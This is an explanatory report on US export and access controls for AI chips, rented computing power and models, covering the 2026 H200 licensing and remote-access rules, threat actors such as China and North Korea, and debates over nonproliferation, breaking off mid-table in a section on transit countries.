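# Threat actors in AI access controls, from rival powers to states funded by cyber theft

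## Chips, cloud and models: what access controls are and whom they exclude

Access controls on artificial intelligence are the rules and technical measures that determine who may obtain AI chips, rented computing power or AI models. Governments set some of these controls, and those set by the United States matter most because American companies design the leading AI chips and train many of the strongest models. Companies set the rest through their terms for opening and closing accounts. The people these controls should keep out are usually called "adversaries" or "malicious actors", terms that can cover the Chinese state, a North Korean thief and a contractor with a valid password. These three want AI for different purposes, which require very different amounts of computing power, so a control that stops one may not stop another.

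### Three layers and their gatekeepers

Someone who wants advanced AI can buy chips, rent chips in another company's data centre, or use a model that another company has trained.

The rules on chips are the most detailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Before a seller ships an advanced chip abroad, it must check what the chip is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. If any answer triggers a licence requirement, the seller must apply to BIS and wait for a decision before shipping.

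The most important list for determining which countries are excluded is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the list follows the State Department's embargo notices, and the State Department's version governs where the two differ. Officials drew up the list to stop arms sales, but it now also helps determine who may buy AI chips. It groups China, which could build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) itself, with Belarus, Libya and Venezuela, which show no sign of doing so.

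A buyer cannot escape the list by opening an office elsewhere. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, just as it would to sell them to the parent. BIS has required this since November 2023 and confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which also covers companies headquartered in Macau.

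Exporters can still sell chips that require a licence if BIS approves their application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the application unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its facts. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that in January 2026 BIS dropped the presumption of denial for some chips bound for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, provided the exporter meets strict conditions.

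BIS also keeps the Entity List, and a seller needs a licence to send controlled goods to any company on it, even if the same goods could go to other companies without one. The requirement can apply outside the United States too. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) now needs a BIS licence to send such chips to these entities.

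The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial and trade sanctions, which focus on people and money rather than goods. According to a note in BIS's country list, the Treasury maintains a comprehensive embargo on Cuba and Iran, and embargoes on particular persons such as designated terrorists and drug traffickers. American companies generally may not do business with anyone under such an embargo, whether the product is a chip, a cloud account or a chatbot subscription.

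For years, these rules did not cover rented computing power. An exporter needed a licence to ship a chip to a Chinese company, but a data centre in Southeast Asia could buy the same chip and rent it to that company by the hour. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Chinese firms that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips could rent them this way until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the hardware.

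Renting computing power involves no shipment for customs to inspect, so control at this layer depends on the know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. Where BIS licenses chips for China, the importer must screen its own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, against US lists of prohibited parties, as the law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For data centres elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the exporter to hold records of the data centre's checks, including whether persons from D:5 countries own or control its customers, even indirectly. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve that "red flag" before it ships.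 The system is weak because much of the checking falls to companies that earn money from the customer.

The companies themselves are the main gatekeepers for models. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests to it over the internet. The company can monitor, limit or close a customer's account. It can also restrict a release by offering the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users it has vetted. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, because they publish the parameters (the numbers produced by training) and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy unobserved.

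BIS tried to cover chips and models in one rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted countries and companies access to the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips that train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

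### Five kinds of actor

A rival power is a state that could build frontier AI itself and whose progress the controls aim to slow. In practice this means China. BIS said in 2024 that the purpose of its rules was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, notes that the clusters that train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Buying, powering and cooling that many chips leaves traces, which makes chip licences a plausible tool against a rival power.

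Chips or computing power may reach the target of a control through transit countries, which are not targets themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS named five in its November 2026 rule because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such countries mostly want ordinary things from AI, namely investment, a data-centre industry and services for their own people. But they may receive large numbers of chips. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Toner mentioned reports that the United Arab Emirates was getting hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips. At that scale, a licensing officer has to worry about a data centre's tenants even if its owner is respectable.

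North Korea is the main example here of a sanctioned smaller state. *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, an essay by the security company Recorded Future, argues that the regime does not need to win an AI race. (Lazarus is a common name for North Korea's state hackers, and AGI means artificial general intelligence.) The regime lives partly on stolen cryptocurrency, and the essay argues that it would benefit greatly from a 20 to 30 per cent productivity gain in the thefts it already commits. The essay does not show how it derived that figure, and Recorded Future sells protection against such attacks, but the argument does not depend on the figure. A hacker who wants help with phishing messages and malicious code needs an account on a hosted model, or a modest machine that can run an open-weight one.

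Criminal and terrorist groups want similar help, to make money or cause mass harm, but they usually lack a state's staff and patience. Toner's examples are a novice who hacks the US power grid and another who engineers smallpox in a garage, and she pictures the hardware as eight graphics processors in a basement. Some of these plans face bigger obstacles than computing power. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that no text supplies.

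The licence threshold in the November 2026 rule equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Eight such chips provide about one per cent of the threshold, and a cluster of 200,000 exceeds it by a factor of more than 250. BIS set the threshold with large developers in mind. A criminal gang or a hacking unit could rent all the computing power it needs and stay far below the threshold, although sanctions law may still forbid the rental.

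Insiders and contractors don't need their own computing power because they already have access. Their motives range from curiosity to theft on behalf of a state. Recorded Future distinguishes two cases that news coverage tends to confuse. In contractor misuse, a real employee of an outside vendor uses real credentials for something the vendor never authorised. This happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. In fraudulent hiring, someone gets real credentials under a false identity, as North Korean IT workers do. A company might catch contractor misuse by monitoring behaviour and limiting each vendor's access to what the job requires, but it has to verify identity before hiring to catch an impostor. Country-based restrictions do little in either case, since the employer named on the contract may be acceptable.

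### Slowing a rival and preventing harm

People debating access controls often confuse the aim of slowing a state's development of frontier AI with that of preventing harmful use of existing AI. Toner told Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of US export controls. She said hostility to China was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support before anyone had worked out how to tell whether it was succeeding.

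Suppose a control delays Chinese developers by a year. That achieves the aim of slowing China relative to the United States. But if the aim was to stop people from using AI to break into power stations, the delay helps only to the extent that the power stations use the year to repair their defences. Toner calls the first kind of aim a frontier target, which moves as the best systems improve, and the second a fixed-capability target, which does not move. For example, the ability to help a novice make a known virus is as dangerous in an old model as in a new one.

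The clearest attempt to give each aim its own policy is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It proposes deterrence for rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and the sabotage it describes ranges from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

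A terrorist group has no giant data centre to lose, so the strategy for rogue actors is nonproliferation. As Toner describes it, governments would track where advanced chips are and restrict their spread, developers would lock down the parameters of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make the models less likely to help with an attack. She adds that these measures are aimed at malicious actors and that the paper deals with great-power competition elsewhere.

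In practice, BIS uses US chip controls chiefly against China, the rival that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would deter by other means. North Korea also fits their scheme poorly. It has no known frontier project to sabotage, which places it with the rogue actors, but it has far more money, staff and time than a lone terrorist.

Toner accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but thinks indefinite nonproliferation is the wrong response. The best models cost more to train each year, she argues, but once someone reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, Toner suggests, they would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of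 land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would likewise grow more intrusive and less effective as the number of people to watch increased.

Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism for halting large training runs, concedes that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold of computing power obsolete. It recommends that an expert panel keep revising the threshold. This may be enough to limit the largest clusters, but it helps much less in restricting a fixed capability, because the threshold would eventually have to fall to the computing power of a gaming computer.

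Toner would treat the time between the first dangerous model and its cheap copies as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders. She does not object to limited delays, which lengthen the buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share her doubts about nonproliferation, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They conclude that real enforcement would require restrictions on open-weight models and even on ordinary paid access to hosted ones. A few months is also little time for a hospital to rebuild its network, and Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short.

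Toner considers chip controls on a rival power a far more realistic way to limit how many players can build the largest clusters, and this objection doesn't count against them. It applies to controls aimed at sanctioned states and criminal groups, which can do a great deal of damage with last year's capabilities. Delaying their access to newer models may still help. If a cryptocurrency exchange gets a better model a few months before thieves do, it has a chance to find the holes in its own systems first.

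## China: the H200 licence rule and the remote-access rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), citing China's military modernisation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that since 2018 the government has also openly sought to curtail China's access to advanced computing and AI applications. The 2023 rule required a licence even for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that rented it from a Malaysian owner.

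In January 2026, BIS eased its controls on selling some chips to China. In November, it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips located outside China.

### January 2026: selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

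A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP, the EAR's measure of computing power) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 is far over it, at about 36,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit just under the limits would not qualify.

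Meeting these limits only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that making the chips will not take up foundry capacity needed for chips bound for the United States. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips' performance matches the application. The laboratory may have no financial interest in any party to the deal.

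BIS also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers, and the exporter to give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A North Korean front company that rented H200 time in Shanghai ought to appear on that list. But the exporter depends on the Chinese data centre for the information, and the centre's operator may not know who is behind the front company or may choose not to ask. BIS may check certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but checking a data centre's customer list inside China would be difficult without Chinese cooperation.

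The easier treatment covers only chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. A company in Shenzhen could therefore get H200s for its own building more easily than for a subsidiary in Johor.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and the testing requirement also brings them through US customs on their way to China. The government presumably plans to collect its 25 per cent there. Morgan Lewis reports that the rule came in parallel with higher US tariffs on semiconductors at the same performance thresholds.

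### November 2026: section 744.24

The second rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's current term for AI.)

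The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Suppose an American server maker wants to ship 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Osaka that rents capacity to an AI company from Shenzhen. BIS does not require a licence simply because the destination is Japan, so whether the server maker needs one depends on what the data centre does with its chips.

The server maker first checks whether its goods fall under the section, which covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The section applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those American companies own.

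The next test is whether the data centre's customer is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The Shenzhen company counts, and so would its Singapore subsidiary. Access through a middleman also counts, because the section covers access provided "to or for" such a company. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a seller may have to ask whether an acceptable customer is training models for an unacceptable one.

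The server maker then adds up the computing power that these customers receive or will receive. It needs a licence if the chips involved have an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because the total includes "linked data centers", and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster describes such centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

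The section applies only if the server maker has "knowledge" of all this. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a server maker with strong reason to suspect a Chinese tenant cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told it. It also cannot protect itself by asking no questions. According to an analysis of the rule in the National Law Review (2026), an unresolved red flag about the data centre's customer checks counts as knowledge.

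If all these conditions are met, the server maker must apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the section does not impose a ban, but none of the EAR's usual licence exceptions apply.

The obligation continues after delivery. Suppose the Osaka operator has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips, but a year later it rents 1,000 of them to the Shenzhen company. The operator needs a licence because BIS treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)". The EAR otherwise uses this term for goods that change hands or purpose within a foreign country. An operator that bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter also needs a licence.

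Data centres that were already providing such customers with "significant" computing power before 19 November got a 90-day grace period. They must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text quoted by Morrison Foerster. Because they must hold the licence by that date, an operator that applies in January could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, though the word seems to refer to the 12,000,000 threshold.

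Under the rule's one notable exception, a data centre needs no licence for computing power that runs only a "commercial recommender system", the software with which online shops and social media companies choose which products or videos to show each user. Someone must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest. A cluster that ranks videos and also trains a chatbot does not qualify, even if it does the two jobs at different times. This is difficult to enforce because the same chips can do both jobs, and BIS would have to check from another country how they are being used.

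The National Law Review analysis lists remote access as one of three routes that the rule narrows. The second is diversion through third countries, and BIS now requires licences for exports to five named destinations. The third is manufacture abroad, where a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and pays a foreign foundry to make it. BIS removed some of the ways a foundry could show that such a chip was not a controlled data-centre chip. Only a country with a serious chip-design industry could use this route, so narrowing it has little effect on North Korea or Belarus.

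### What the threshold measures

The EAR calculates the TPP of a chip from the manufacturer's own performance claims:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural network computation consists largely of this step. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip works faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the formula multiplies by the bit length to correct for this.

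An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide 757 H100s to covered companies without a licence, and with the 758th it crosses the line. The H200 has the same TPP, because Nvidia improved its memory and left its peak computing speed unchanged. The National Law Review analysis gives approximate figures for other chips:

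| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 B300 chips, are enough to exceed it.

By a rough calculation, 758 H100s could perform a little under 10^25 training operations in a year. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that peak, or about 3 × 10^17 operations per second across all the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Leading developers passed that level years ago, and they do not spend a year on one training run. A Chinese laboratory limited to 757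 H100s could still adapt existing models, run experiments and serve a modest number of users, but it could not train a competitor to the best American systems.

BIS set the threshold low enough to cover the ordinary commercial work of mid-sized Chinese AI companies. A much higher threshold would still have blocked the largest training runs. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre, which makes the threshold stricter still for data centres with many Chinese tenants. Ten start-ups with 80 H100s each would together exceed it. The rule seems more lenient towards a single company that rents from several providers. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, no provider would exceed the threshold, unless the developer joined the sites into one network and so made them "linked".

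All this suggests that the target is corporate developers in China. The rule also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and the rest of Country Group D:5, but VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes its main aim as stopping Chinese companies from renting computing time abroad to get around the limits on chip sales. The exception for recommender systems also suggests that BIS was thinking of commercial customers, some of the largest of which are Chinese. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

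### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from BIS's regulations. BIS had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers and for small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit is more than double the new threshold, although the old limit applied to chips shipped to a customer and the new one applies to computing power made available to covered companies.

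Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place for the next eighteen months, so companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance, as Pillsbury put it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the decision was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

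The Diffusion Rule was also the only part of the EAR that dealt directly with trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights (main parameters) of certain advanced models. An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, determines which licence rules apply to an item. The control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and exempted open-weight models. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to many foreign destinations.

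The status of this control was unclear after May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted at the time that BIS had not specifically addressed it. The November rule deleted ECCN 4E091 without replacing it. The EAR now has detailed controls on the computing power a Chinese company might use to train a model, but no dedicated control on the finished weights of an American model. The company that owns those weights is mainly responsible for protecting them.

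### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing power

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS regulates exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. A customer who rents a chip receives no item, and BIS previously advised that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes this advice and doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

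The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle the matter by extending the 2018 law to access through cloud services. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access and that China could therefore reach American technology through the cloud, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, as VOA reports, but the Senate has not. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power.

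In the rule, BIS defends the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. The design of section 744.24 partly supports this. A server maker that ships chips to Osaka is exporting an item, and BIS has long made export licences depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. A condition about the recipient's tenants is unusual, but it still applies to an export.

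BIS has a weaker legal case against an operator who already owns the chips. If the operator replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner, so BIS has to argue that the new tenancy is itself a transfer. The case is weaker still if the tenant was there before the rule, because then the use hasn't changed either. This may be why the 90-day clause relies on the threat of future export restrictions. BIS can refuse an operator new chips without proving that its current business is illegal, and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers. A court may one day have to decide the question, but an operator that needs BIS's approval for its next order will hesitate to sue.

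BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023. On its reading, exporters have needed a licence since then to supply chips "for" a Chinese company, including chips in a data centre where the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50 per cent of the total computing power. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rented 6,000 to a Chinese company in 2024 would therefore have received the chips in breach of the rules. If it had rented out 4,000, it would have complied at the time but would need a licence now. BIS says that companies in breach should report themselves.

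The words "for an entity" can be read this way. Exporters also had some warning, since BIS said in May 2025 that access to computing power could be a red flag. Nvidia seems to have acted on that warning shortly before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that earlier in November Nvidia told data-centre operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies, which would allow them to pass a 50 per cent test.

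Most of the other evidence is against BIS. It had published the advice that computing services fell outside the EAR and had supported a bill to bring them in. Specialists did not read the 2023 rule as a ban either. After BIS set aside the Diffusion Rule, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the remote-access loophole appeared to be open again, and the same lawyers are now openly sarcastic about the retroactive claim. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS tried to punish a company for renting out chips in 2024, the company could quote BIS's advice in its defence. The claim may be more useful for persuading companies to come forward and hand over their records.

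### Selling the chips while restricting the rentals

The November rule may require a Chinese company to get US permission to rent 758 H200s in Osaka, while the January rule gives it a way to own H200s in China. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, the 50 per cent cap would allow 200,000 for China, over 260 times the November threshold. Critics in Congress think the Commerce Department has been too lenient. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, according to Tang, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused the department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

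BIS argued that the January rule's conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. American companies can buy B200s and B300s, while China gets an older chip in limited numbers, and only if American customers have not had to wait. Unlike smuggling, a licensed sale also leaves a record of the buyer, the quantity and the remote users.

This defence works only if having the newest chips matters far more than total computing power. BIS's own unit, aggregate TPP, suggests that the total matters a great deal, because it counts 758 H200s as roughly equal to 334 B200s. The equivalence is imperfect because the older chips need more electricity and cabling for the same work, but a well-funded developer can pay for both. The two rules are compatible if BIS licenses few H200s. If it licenses them up to the cap, China could gain more computing power from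 the January rule than it loses from the November one.

The inconsistency probably has a political origin. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The timing was also awkward. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, as Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said on X that the Huang affair had prompted the rule. Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, returned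 to Nvidia before the end of the month with Trump's help.

### How much computing power is at stake

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplies about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The institute had expected rentals to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. These figures are educated guesses, because outsiders cannot count the chips directly. They are best read as an upper limit on the computing power the rule could take away, because the rule exempts recommender systems, small rentals fall under its threshold and BIS may license some of the rest.

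Even so, losing a large part of that quarter would hurt. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Mint that the rule was "a pretty big shift" if Washington enforced it at least half-heartedly. American companies could also take over the chips that Chinese tenants have to give up, which would widen the gap further. Or the chips' owners could smuggle them into China, where BIS could no longer track them. The US government is sending more export-control officers to its embassies to prevent this. That will be hard, since Nvidia's B300s, which the United States bars from sale to China, recently turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom.

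### China's response

The Chinese government objects to the controls in principle. On 17 November, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the United States had stretched the concept of national security and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It had made a similar complaint in June about earlier American moves to close "loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

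Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes the Foreign Ministry calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". On jurisdiction, the rule can require a Malaysian company to ask the US government for permission before renting machines it owns in Malaysia to a Chinese customer. The United States justifies this on the grounds that the chips depend on American technology and remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. Governments that accept this reasoning for the sale of a chip may be less willing to accept it for every later use.

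Chinese experts quoted in the same article said the rule would not stop China's progress in AI. If the government agreed, it would have less reason to object so strongly, though it might still do so to protect the companies concerned.

In November, about a week after China threatened countermeasures, its Commerce Ministry extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the Hindustan Times that China was showing "some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how badly the rule hurt Chinese companies.

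## Malaysia, Singapore and other transit countries

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to Chinese demand for rented computing power. It says smugglers probably took some chips into China too, but questions why anyone would bother when renting seemed legal.

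BIS had already extended some of its chip restrictions to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries in 2023, after it saw Chinese entities using third countries to get restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The four Southeast Asian importers stayed outside the licence requirement. A draft rule in July 2025 would have added two of them, Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*, but BIS waited until November 2026 and then added all four, along with Brazil.

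### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule limits remote access at data centres everywhere. It also changes section 742.6 of the EAR so that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS abolished an exception for small orders, so even a single H100 server for a university in Kuala Lumpur appears to need a licence.

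BIS justified the requirement by finding that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will reach China or other restricted destinations without permission. It reviews applications case by case. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, BIS considers whether the sale would harm US national security or foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. BIS could therefore block a sale to a careful company in Jakarta if Indonesian customs enforcement is poor.

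An exporter needs no licence under this section if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but it must report its shipments to BIS. The reports are due by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft can thus fill a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to decide on a licence. Microsoft is still subject to the remote-access limits, so it couldn't rent the whole data centre to a Chinese developer.

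The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA reports that the department's possible responses include restricting imports from them.

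### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed licences from 2023 and had long been on lists of countries that BIS treats with suspicion. In July 2026, BIS moved it to Country Group A:5, generally reserved for close allies, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to prevent diversion. Money was also a factor. The two governments had signed an AI agreement in May 2025, and Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) notes that BIS approved chips for Emirati recipients subject to a commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

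BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted named recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists them as UAE government agencies, eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI), the Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for an advisory opinion. Other private companies in the UAE can apply too, through a process that The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls "undefined".

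The terms compare as follows, leaving aside the remote-access limits, which apply in all six countries:

| Recipient of the chips | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight named US companies | No licence; monthly reports | No licence |
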